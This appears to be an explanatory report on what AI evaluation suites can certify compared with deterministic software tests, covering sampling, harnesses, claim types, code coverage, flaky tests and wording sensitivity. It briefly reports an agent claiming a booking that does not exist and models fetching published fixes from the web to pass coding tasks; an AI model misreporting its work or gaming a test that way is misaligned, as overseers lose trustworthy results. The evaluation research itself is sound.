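# What evaluation suites can certify about AI system behaviour, compared with deterministic software testing

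## What is an evaluation suite, and what kinds of claim can it support?

An evaluation suite, or eval, consists of a fixed set of prompts or tasks, a way of running an AI system on them, and a scorer that labels each result a pass or a failure. Companies use these suites to decide whether a system is ready for release, and government institutes use them to measure what new models can do. The International AI Safety Report 2025, quoted in Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, uses "evaluation" more broadly to include audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

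Software engineers new to evals often call them unit tests for AI. Hughes (2026), in *Your AI Eval Isn’t a Test. It’s a Measurement*, reports hearing this on more than one project and considers the comparison useful up to a point. Most conventional software is deterministic, meaning that the same input and internal state always give the same output, so a test that passes once will pass again under the same conditions. A language model is stochastic. It draws its outputs from a probability distribution, so the same input can give different results, and a pass shows only what happened on that run.

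Suppose a retailer wants a language model to answer its customers. The assistant can grant refunds of up to $100, but it must refer larger requests to staff without promising the money. Before launch, the retailer's engineers write 300 scenarios, such as a customer with a broken television, or one who insists that someone on the phone already agreed to a $400 refund. They run the assistant once on each scenario, and it never promises a refund over $100. After launch, it will handle a million conversations a month. Whether the test results support a claim about those conversations depends on how the assistant produces its replies, exactly what the engineers tested, and the kind of claim.

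### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities. This is called sampling. The software then adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length, as described in *Generation*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University.

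A setting called temperature controls how strongly the sampling favours the likeliest tokens. If the vocabulary holds *n* tokens and the model gives them the scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>n</sub>, then at temperature *T* the chance of picking token *k* is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{e^{s_1/T} + e^{s_2/T} + \dots + e^{s_n/T}}$$

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens, whose probabilities at temperature 1 are 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3%. Halving the temperature changes them to about 73%, 18%, 7%, 1% and 0.3%. The order stays the same and the most likely token becomes more likely, while the least likely becomes about ten times rarer but can still be chosen. Some systems add filters that remove the least likely tokens. These filters are only a limited help with the refund rule, because a forbidden promise can consist entirely of ordinary, likely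 words.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so most software treats the setting as an instruction to pick the likeliest token every time. This makes the system deterministic in principle, but NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, reports that outputs still vary. One cause is the way providers process many customers' requests in batches. Tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen, and every token after that may then differ. Some current systems do not offer the setting. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers of two of the strongest models to leave temperature out of their requests.

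The refund assistant is also an agent, a system that uses tools in a loop and decides for itself how to do a task. It looks up the order, reads the refund policy and perhaps issues a payment. The result of each step goes into the text from which the model produces the next, so an early mistake can compound. If the assistant misreads the order value in its second step, every later reply may rest on the wrong figure. The software that gives the model instructions and tools, and carries out the actions it chooses, is called a harness or scaffold.

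### The parts of a suite

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines terms that fit most suites. A task is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success, such as one of the retailer's 300 scenarios. A trial is one attempt at a task. The transcript is the full record of a trial, including every message and tool call. The outcome is the state of the world when the trial ends. An assistant may write that it has booked a flight when no booking exists in the airline's database, and a suite that checks only the final message would miss this. The evaluation harness is the software that runs the trials, records them and adds up the scores.

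The scorer deserves the most suspicion. It may be a few lines of code, a second language model with written criteria, or a person. Code is cheap to run and repeatable but tends to reject good answers in an unexpected form. A model can judge free text, but its verdicts vary and must be checked against human judgement. Anthropic's guide includes a sample scorer for a customer-support agent that checks, among other things, that any refund the agent issues is for no more than 100. For the retailer, that check would catch a payment of $400 but miss a promise of $400 typed into the chat. Since the rule is about promises, the scorer has to assess the chat text and distinguish "I'll refund you $400" from "I'll ask whether we can refund you $400". If it can't, the 300 passes may include undetected failures. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, argues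 more generally that a pass looks the same whether or not the evaluator could have detected a failure.

### A result belongs to the whole set-up

A model's score can depend heavily on the scorer, the tasks and the harness. In one case from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark (a suite that many groups share). A researcher then found that the scorer rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after the faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive harness.

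How much the harness matters by itself is disputed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks it often matters more than the choice between leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems, in one harness and 55.4% in another. But most such comparisons rest on a single run of each combination, and scores vary between runs even with the same model and harness.

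Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses and added the missing control by rerunning combinations with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with the same harness. No harness led consistently across the models, but some pairings differed considerably. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and, on a different set of tasks, led one of them by 14 points with another model. The strong claim about harnesses therefore looks overstated for these coding tasks, but a tester still cannot assume that a result from one harness will hold in another.

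Less obvious changes count too. Claude models have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. If a request omits it, Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. A retailer that relied on the default and switched between these models would therefore change both the model and the effort level. Anthropic advises customers making this switch to set the effort explicitly and rerun their own evals.

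The number of trials is also part of the set-up. An agent may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, but if it passes a single trial of each, the results will look the same. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser and colleagues, 2026) treats outcome consistency, which is whether an agent reliably succeeds or reliably fails when it repeats the same task, as a property worth measuring separately. The retailer ran each scenario once, so it has no direct measure of outcome consistency.

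NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider that served it, the prompt templates, the settings, the number of trials and the scoring method. With those details, "the assistant passed" becomes the narrower claim that this version of the model, served by this provider with these instructions, tools and settings, gave no reply that this scorer marked as a forbidden promise when run once on each of these 300 scenarios.

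### Four kinds of claim

People draw different conclusions from a result like that, and it can be decisive evidence for one and almost no evidence for another.

| Kind of claim | Example | What one failure does | What many passes do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | "The assistant can break the refund limit." | Proves it | Leave it open |
| Statistical | "It breaks the limit less than once in 100 conversations of this kind." | Counts against it, more or less heavily depending on the number of trials | Support it, more strongly as trials accumulate |
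| Comparative | "It breaks the limit no more often than the last version did." | Settles little without the last version's results | Support it only alongside the last version's results |
| Universal | "It never breaks the limit." | Refutes it | Cannot prove it |

An existential claim needs only one example. Researchers who look for dangerous capabilities rely on this: if a model breaks into a test computer once, it can do so. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds, since the system can do at least that much. However, the example has to demonstrate the capability being claimed. In early runs by Liu and Han that allowed web access, models from two families fetched the published fix from the internet in 71% of their trials. A pass earned that way shows that a model can find the answer,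 but not that it can repair the program.

Failing to find an example of a behaviour proves much less than finding one. Barnett and Thiergart point to a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of security flaws of one type. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly, so the first figure was far below the limit of its ability. The retailer's 300 scenarios could likewise miss a behaviour if none of them includes a very persistent customer.

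A single forbidden promise refutes the universal claim that "the assistant never breaks the limit" and proves the opposite claim, that "the assistant can break the limit". Passes cannot prove the universal claim, because customers can phrase a request in endlessly many ways, and even for one phrasing the 300 trials sampled only one of many possible replies. This is awkward for a safety rule, because "must not promise" sounds universal, and a universal claim is what the retailer would most like to make.

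The passes support a statistical claim. A run of 300 passes would be extremely unlikely if the assistant broke the limit in a tenth of conversations like these, but expected if it did so once in a million. The clean run therefore makes high failure rates implausible but does not rule out very low ones. Hughes says more generally that an individual case can pass or fail, while the score of the whole suite is a measurement with a margin of error. The claim also concerns a population, in this case conversations like the ones the engineers wrote. Applying it to real customers assumes that their conversations are similar, which the score does not test.

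Developers probably use comparative claims most, because they have to decide whether each change to a prompt or model has made things worse. Anthropic recommends keeping a regression suite of tasks that the system already handles and should pass almost every time, so that a drop in the score signals that something has broken. But an unchanged system's results also vary somewhat between runs, as the reruns by Liu and Han showed, and a tester who does not know the size of that variation can easily mistake it for a change. Even if the old assistant and the new one each pass all 300 scenarios, one may still fail several times as often as the other, at rates too low for 300 trials to reveal.

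### What it means to certify

In this report, to certify a claim means to support it to a stated standard and to give its conditions and remaining uncertainty. A suite therefore certifies a particular claim about a system in a particular set-up, and "certified safe" has no clear meaning without a specific claim. The retailer might be able to certify, at a stated confidence level, that its assistant breaks the refund limit at less than a stated rate in conversations like its scenarios, but it could not use the same evidence to certify that the assistant never breaks the limit.

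An authorised body issues a legal certificate under a law or an official scheme. The certificate may allow its holder to sell a product or bid for a contract, even if the tests behind it were weak. Conversely, a careful evaluation can certify a claim in the evidential sense when no scheme exists and nobody issues a document.

Both depend on a standard, which should be set before testing. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a structured record of how an agent performed over repeated tests. As a condition for issuing the record, the proposal calls for evaluators to fix the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin. The retailer would have to write down the failure rate it can tolerate, and the confidence it requires, before anyone sees the assistant's results on the 300 scenarios. If it chose the threshold afterwards, it could always pick one that the assistant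 had met.

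## What does a passing test suite show about deterministic software?

Engineers rarely set a tolerable failure rate for a single software test, because a deterministic program either gives the right output for an input or it doesn't. *Testing Overview*, Bender's guide to testing at Google, describes a simple test that creates a calculator, calls its subtract function with 2 and 5, and passes if the result is −3.

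The pass proves that this version of the calculator, starting from this state, will always return −3 for these two numbers. The starting state matters because a program's output can depend on what it has stored. A refund system, for example, may treat a customer's second claim differently from the first. By itself, the pass doesn't guarantee the result in any other case, even subtracting 2 from 5.

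Software companies get a lot of use out of this narrow guarantee. In regression testing, developers change a program and then rerun the tests it passed before. Ziftci and Cavalcanti explain in *De-Flake Your Tests* that developers typically submit a change if every test passes and investigate if any test fails. This practice relies on determinism. If a test passed yesterday and fails today under the same conditions, something in the code must have changed, so the developer can start by looking at the changes.

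Bender describes how testing changed the Google Web Server, which serves search queries. At one point around 2005, more than 80% of its releases contained bugs that affected users, and the team had to withdraw them. The team then required tests with every code change and ran them continuously. Within a year the number of emergency releases had halved, although developers were making more changes than ever. This is one team's history without a comparison group, but it fits the purpose of regression tests, which is to stop a change from breaking something that used to work. They do this only for the cases that somebody thought to test.

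### Why passing tests cannot prove a program correct

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra explained the limits of testing with a piece of hardware. A computer at his university contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers, and Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, asked how anyone could know that it worked. A 27-bit integer has 2<sup>27</sup> possible values, or about 134 million, so the number of possible multiplications is

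$$2^{27} \times 2^{27} = 2^{54} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{16}$$

Each one took tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, trying them all would take about 11,400 years, which agrees with Dijkstra's figure of more than 10,000.

The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so testers cannot check only those. Programmers want to multiply two numbers without thinking about which numbers will turn up, which is safe only if every multiplication is right. A sample of tests cannot establish that, because it may miss whole classes of critical cases, such as products in which a carry runs through every digit.

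Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly demonstrate the multiplier's correctness while treating it as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. They have to use its internal structure. If the circuit consists of many copies of one small adder, for instance, an engineer can test the adder on every possible input and then reason about how the copies work together. Dijkstra thought the same was true of programs, and programmers still quote his summary that testing can be used to show the presence of bugs, "but never to show ...".

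Faster computers have not removed the problem. A processor core that performs a billion multiplications a second could try all 2<sup>54</sup> pairs in about seven months, and a thousand such cores could do it in five hours. But today's processors multiply 64-bit integers, and trying all 2<sup>128</sup> pairs would take about 10<sup>19</sup> years even at a trillion a second. Dijkstra noticed that people take on bigger problems as their machines improve.

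A large program is also unlikely to be correct unless each of its components is very likely to be correct. If a program has *N* components and each is correct with probability *p*, Dijkstra put the chance that the whole program is correct at roughly *p*<sup>N</sup>. With 1,000 components, this is about 37% if each is 99.9% likely to be correct, and about 0.004% if each is 99% likely. The formula is only a rough guide because it treats mistakes in different components as independent.

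Dijkstra's famous line about testing has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the quotation, points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can sometimes try them all. A multiplier for 8-bit integers has 65,536 cases, which would take 1.3 seconds to test at 20 microseconds each. A tester could also check a calendar function on every date within 10,000 years of today, about 7.3 million days. Passing every case proves that the function is correct for all those inputs, provided the output depends on nothing else and the tester knows the right answer each time. When there are too many inputs to try, testers can sample them from expected use and estimate a failure rate, but this supports only a statistical claim.

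### How structure extends a pass to other inputs

Suppose the retailer's payment system is ordinary code that should pay a refund automatically if the amount is at most $100 and the order is at most 30 days old, and refer every other request to staff. Instead of trying every amount, a tester can divide the inputs into equivalence classes, groups that the program should treat alike, and test one member of each. In the strict version that the essay on Dijkstra describes, the tester first proves that if the program is right for one member of a class, it is right for all of them. A single passing test then completes the proof for that class.

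Testers usually assume this without proving it, but they can have good reason to. If the code contains a single comparison between the amount and $100, anyone who reads it can see that $40 and $41 take the same path. A mistake is more likely in the comparison itself, so testers also try boundary values on either side of the limit, such as $100.00 and $100.01.

Code coverage measures how much of a program's structure the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of the program's executable statements that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of branches that they take, where an "if" has one branch for true and another for false. Here is an attempt at the retailer's rule with two mistakes in it:

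```
function decide(amount, days):
    if amount < 100 or days <= 30:
        return "pay"
    else:
        return "refer to staff"
```

The programmer wrote "or" where the rule needs "and", and "<" where it needs "<=". Suppose the suite has two tests, a $40 refund on a 10-day-old order and a $400 refund on a 60-day-old order. The function correctly pays the $40 and refers the $400, so both tests pass. Together they run every statement and take both branches, which gives the suite full statement and branch coverage. Yet the function would pay out $400 on any order less than a month old.

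| Refund | Age of order | Correct decision | Code with "or" | Code with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 10 days | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| $400 | 60 days | Refer | Refer | Refer |
| $400 | 10 days | Refer | **Pay** | Refer |
| $40 | 60 days | Refer | **Pay** | Refer |
| $100 | 10 days | Pay | Pay | **Refer** |

(Bold marks a wrong decision.)

A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), would have exposed the "or". It applies to decisions made up of several conditions, such as the two comparisons in the retailer's function. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define it as requiring tests to show that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome. The faulty function therefore needs one test in which only the amount is within its limit and another in which only the age is. Both fail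 because the function pays when it should refer.

Once the programmer has changed "or" to "and", three tests are enough for full MC/DC: $40 at 10 days, $400 at 10 days and $40 at 60 days. All three pass, but the function refers a refund of exactly $100 to staff when, under the rule, it should pay it. Before the repair, the function handled this case correctly only because the "or" hid the second mistake. A boundary test at $100 would find that mistake.

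MC/DC requires fewer tests than trying every combination of conditions. NASA's software handbook notes that a decision with *n* conditions has 2<sup>n</sup> combinations, which is often too many to run. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, while MC/DC may need as few as 11 tests. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* explains that safety-critical software on commercial transport aircraft must achieve MC/DC, though many developers in an industry survey considered the cost exorbitant.

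Coverage measures count only code that exists. If the retailer's rule also allowed only one refund per order and the programmer forgot this, the function would have no branch for that limit, and the tests could still cover every branch. Bender adds that running a line of code does not verify that it worked. A test could call the function without checking the result and still raise the coverage figure.

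### Whether higher coverage means finding more faults

Coverage might still be useful in practice if suites with more of it usually catch more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, investigated this with five open-source Java programs of about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 suites by randomly sampling each program's existing tests, with 1,000 suites at each of several sizes, from 3 tests to as many as 3,000. For faults, they used a tool to generate thousands of mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as a reversed condition. A suite detects a mutant if any of its tests fail on that copy.

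Across suites of all sizes, those with higher coverage detected more mutants. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the five programs. However, adding tests to a suite tends to raise its coverage and also gives it more chances to catch a fault, so the researchers next compared suites of the same size. The relationship was always weaker. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, tau fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage were hardly better predictors of mutant detection than statement coverage.

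Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal a poorly tested part of a program, but that high coverage does not show that a suite is good. Their study was limited because the random suites rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found the strongest relationship between coverage and effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes also assumed that any mutant missed by a program's whole test suite behaved the same as the original, which excluded up to 35% of the mutants for one program.

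*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference, seemed to contradict Inozemtseva and Holmes. It compared suites across many real projects, whereas they had compared many suites for the same program. Statement coverage strongly predicted how many mutants a suite detected, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

Six years later, researchers from both sides worked together to explain the conflict. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that holding the number of tests fixed is misleading. Developers write tests to exercise particular behaviours, and the number of tests follows from that. Coverage and size are also so closely linked that fixing one necessarily weakens the measured effect of the other, so a weak correlation among equal-sized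 suites does not show that coverage is useless.

Chen and colleagues then ran a more realistic comparison, using 231 real faults from Java programs. For each fault, they picked existing tests at random and kept only those that raised coverage, repeating this 100 times. On average, these suites were more likely to detect the fault than the same number of randomly chosen tests. But when the researchers cut suites that detected a fault down to smaller ones with the same coverage, the smaller suites were substantially less likely to detect it. Coverage helps a developer choose the next test, but it is weak evidence that the finished suite would have caught a serious mistake.

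### How the tester knows the right answer

All of this assumes that the tester can recognise a wrong answer. A test oracle is whatever decides the correct result for a test input. For the calculator it is arithmetic, and for the refund function it is the retailer's written rule. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out in 1982 that many programs have no oracle, or have one that is too difficult to use in practice, and called them "non-testable". People often write a program because they can't get the answer any other way. An engineer who simulates a new bridge design in a storm has no list of correct results to compare with the output.

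Even Dijkstra's multiplier has a version of this problem. A person can check a few products by hand, but checking a million requires a second multiplier, and if both have the same design fault, they will give the same wrong answers. Testers can instead check relationships that must hold whatever the answer is, such as *a* × *b* = *b* × *a*. Such checks catch some faults but miss others; a multiplier that returned zero for every pair would pass this one.

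The oracle can also be wrong. If the retailer's tester shared the programmer's belief that "up to $100" excludes $100, the boundary test would expect a referral and the faulty function would pass. Formal proof has the same weakness, because it shows only that a program conforms to its specification. The essay on Dijkstra specifies a function of a few lines, and its author realised only while checking the essay that the specification was wrong for some inputs. In an AI evaluation, the scorer takes the place of the oracle.

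### Flaky tests

Real software is less repeatable than the calculator. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others, even though the code hasn't changed. Micco (2016), in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, reported that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test, so developers could not assume that a new failure meant they had broken something. In a later count, Google found that around 63,000 of its tests, less than 2% of the total, had a flaky run in one week. Larger tests were much more likely to be flaky.

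Other organisations also have flaky tests. Ziftci and Cavalcanti cite estimates that they caused 5% of test failures in Microsoft's Windows and Dynamics products and 13% on Travis CI, a service that runs tests for other projects. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 649 projects in OpenStack, a collection of cloud-computing software. They found 1,535 flaky tests that affected more than one project, and these tests affected 55% of the projects.

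In one of Ziftci and Cavalcanti's examples, a test stores two items and expects the first to come back first, but the program keeps them in a type of collection that doesn't guarantee any order. Other tests depend on which of two simultaneous tasks finishes first, or on how quickly a remote service responds. In cases like these, the result depends on something the tester neither set nor recorded. The program may still be strictly deterministic, since it would give the same output if all these conditions were the same.

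Engineers therefore have to work to make tests repeatable. According to Bender, Google limits its "small" tests to a single process and forbids them to use the network, read from disk or pause. These limits remove the main sources of variation, but the tests then cover less of the whole system's behaviour.

It can be hard to find out why a test is flaky, or even whether it is. Gültekin, Berndt and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?*, collected 86 tests of complete systems that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The test code and the log of the run together revealed a cause for only 42% of them. They also describe an earlier project that ran the test suites of 24 programs 10,000 times each and still did not find every flaky test. Flaky tests also often fail together, so a dozen simultaneous failures may have a single cause. Parry, Hilton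 and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, analysed 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters with shared causes, with an average of 13.5 tests in each.

The usual response is to run a failing test again. This is expensive: Gültekin and colleagues report that SAP spends 500 hours of computing a day on it for the main version of one database product. It can also hide real faults. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, after which it counts as failed only if it fails three times in a row. If a new bug makes such a test fail half the time, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three runs passes is

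$$1 - 0.5^3 = 0.875$$

so the bug gets through about seven times in eight.

The blogger t0yv0 (2025) argues in *evals are not flaky tests* that retries can be reasonable for ordinary software when the variation comes from outside it, such as from another company's unreliable service. With a language model, the variation is part of the system being tested. If the refund assistant promises $400 on its first attempt and follows the rule on its second, a retry would turn the failure into a pass, but a real customer would already have received the promise.

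## Why does test coverage not carry over to AI models?

Code coverage is informative because programmers write a program's rules into its code. A language model's rules are in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The code that runs the model is short by comparison and stays much the same whatever the model has learned. In outline, it looks like this:

```
function reply(text):
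    repeat:
        x = text converted to numbers
        for each layer of the model:
            x = combine x with the layer's weights
        token = pick a token using x
        if token is the end token:
            return text
        add token to text
```

When a customer types "hello", the computer runs every line of this function and takes both branches of its only "if". One trial therefore gives full statement and branch coverage, even though the function contains no code about refunds. If the retailer swapped in the weights of a model that promises $400 to anyone who asks, the code and the coverage report would stay the same.

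Real inference software has more branches, such as those that handle errors, but measurements support the outline. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) examined 15 neural networks that recognised images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run every line of code for all 15, and for most of them one input was enough. The retailer can still use code coverage for the ordinary software around its model, such as the payment function, but will learn almost nothing from it about what the model will write.

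### Whether a repeatable model would solve the problem

A model's outputs vary even at temperature zero, so random sampling does not fully explain the variation. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured this variation and traced its cause.

The company gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

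The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,230, gets 1,234 and rounds this to 1,230. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,230. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

A model's answer to the same prompt can change with the number of requests that the server processes together. Many engineers blamed graphics chips, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in any order, but Thinking Machines Lab showed that this was not the main cause, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication gets exactly the same result every time. When the number of requests changes, the software may divide the additions differently among the chip's cores, which changes the order of the additions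 and therefore the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, the change in rounding can decide which one the software picks. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, a hidden cause similar to those behind many flaky software tests.

The company then rewrote the relevant operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The change made processing slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely available program for running language models, adopted the method. Anyone who runs an open model can therefore get repeatable output, but customers of a commercial service depend on the provider for it.

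The 80 replies are limited evidence because they came from one prompt. Different wording also often leaves the verdict unchanged, and here a scorer checking Feynman's birthplace would have passed both versions.

If the retailer accepts the slower speed and makes its assistant fully repeatable, each of its 300 passes becomes as certain as the calculator's −3. The assistant will follow the refund rule whenever a customer sends exactly the text that was tested, in exactly the same set-up. This would make regression testing easier.

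But hardly any customer will send one of those texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible 20-token messages, compared with about 10<sup>16</sup> possible multiplications for Dijkstra's circuit. Most of those messages are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try, and the assistant's full input also includes the order details and the earlier conversation. Determinism only guarantees the same output for the same input, so a deterministic model could follow the rule in all 300 scenarios and still break it when a customer adds a comma.

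Hughes makes a related distinction between two sources of uncertainty in an eval score. The model's output can vary between runs, and the questions are only a sample of the situations the system will face. Making the output repeatable removes only the first source.

### What a tester of ordinary software has besides repeatability

The payment function has a complete specification because the retailer's written rule determines the right decision for any amount and order age. The assistant's rule is only one sentence long and leaves cases open, such as whether "I'm sure we'll get the full $400 back to you" counts as a promise. The assistant's inputs are open-ended too. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* points out that ordinary software has interfaces that limit what a user can send, whereas a model accepts almost any text and can return almost anything.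 Some ordinary programs, such as the simulation of a new bridge, also lack a full specification, but the bridge engineer at least knows what form the inputs will take.

A tester can also read the payment function's structure, and so knows that $40 and $41 belong in one class. Nobody can yet read a model's weights in this way and find the boundary between requests it will refer and those it will grant. Pei and colleagues describe a driving network that correctly steered left at a bend but, given a slightly darker version of the same picture, steered right, into the guardrail. Any person would have put both pictures in one class and tested only one.

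Context makes the classes even harder to define. A model's reply depends on all the text in its context, including parts that should make no difference. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reviews studies in which models did worse after researchers added irrelevant text, and others in which the results depended on the order of an argument's premises or the position of an important document. The retailer's customer may demand $400 in the first message or after a long friendly chat, and the refund policy may come before or after the order details. Ordinary programs can also depend on earlier events, but a programmer decided which events to store and wrote the code that uses them.

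All of these problems would remain if the model were perfectly repeatable.

### How much does wording matter?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measures how badly the assumption of equivalence classes fails for text. The researchers had a language model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases too close to the original wording and used two automatic checks to remove any that changed the meaning. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement. The researchers then gave all the versions to 13 models with random sampling turned off.

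Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than about 5 percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 94.0% of school mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues marked each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For GPT-3.5 on one set of factual questions, taking the most common result across the wordings lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points but changed the mark on 21.8% of the questions. Accuracy changed less because some marks moved only between "incorrect" and "not attempted", and gains on some questions could offset losses on others. In the worst cases, the mark changed on 23% of questions, and 47% of the paraphrase sets contained conflicting results.

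A set of checked paraphrases is about the safest equivalence class one could propose for text. If nearly half of such sets can contain a conflict, a tester cannot assume that the result for one paraphrase holds for the others. Some of the conflicts may come from rounding, because a commercial service is not fully repeatable even with sampling turned off. A few paraphrases probably did change the meaning.

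The newest models in that study were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, included two stronger ones and tried other kinds of change as well. They averaged the results over six multiple-choice benchmarks, taking the most harmful change of each kind:

| Model | Points lost to paraphrasing | Points lost to typos, spacing and similar changes |
|---|---|---|
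| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 6.49 |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 5.66 | 9.32 |

Paraphrases had little effect on Claude Opus 4.5, so sensitivity to wording varies between models. But Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may be unusually easy, because the model tidies up the language. Typing mistakes, which real customers make, did more damage to both models.

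*Brittlebench* also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. It splits the variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance between questions} + \text{average variance within a question}$$

Suppose a model faces ten questions in ten wordings each. It gets eight questions right in every wording and the other two right in half of their wordings. It is therefore right 90% of the time, and the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The variance within a question is zero for the first eight and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the other two, which averages 0.05 across all ten. Wording then accounts for 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the variance, even though a tester who used only one wording would see a score of around 90%. In the real experiments, changes in wording and format accounted for up to half of the variance. That is an upper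 limit because each combination ran only once, so some of the variation may have been random.

Studies differ on whether wording also changes how models rank. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, while *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rankings stayed fairly stable under paraphrasing, although scores dropped significantly. Both findings can be true, since two closely matched models can swap places while the rest of the ranking stays the same.

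*The Wording Effect* (2026) reports a much larger figure, an average gap of 74.7 percentage points between the highest and lowest accuracy under different valid phrasings, across eight models and three benchmarks. Because this gap is between extremes, it is not comparable with a change in average accuracy. The direction of the effect agrees with the other studies, since models lost correct answers to rephrasing more often than they gained them.

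### Measuring coverage inside the network

If code coverage says so little, testers could try to measure coverage of something else. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in 2017. A neuron is a small unit in a network that combines its inputs into one number, and the tester counts it as covered if that number exceeds a chosen threshold *t* on at least one test:

$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds } t \text{ on at least one test}}{\text{all neurons in the network}}$$

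In *DeepXplore*, ten inputs ran all of the code but covered no more than 34% of the neurons in any network, and less than 2% in the networks that recognised everyday images. This suggested that most of what the networks had learned was still untested. *DeepXplore* found thousands of errors by searching for inputs that would both activate more neurons and make similar networks disagree, on the reasoning that at least one network must be wrong when they disagree.

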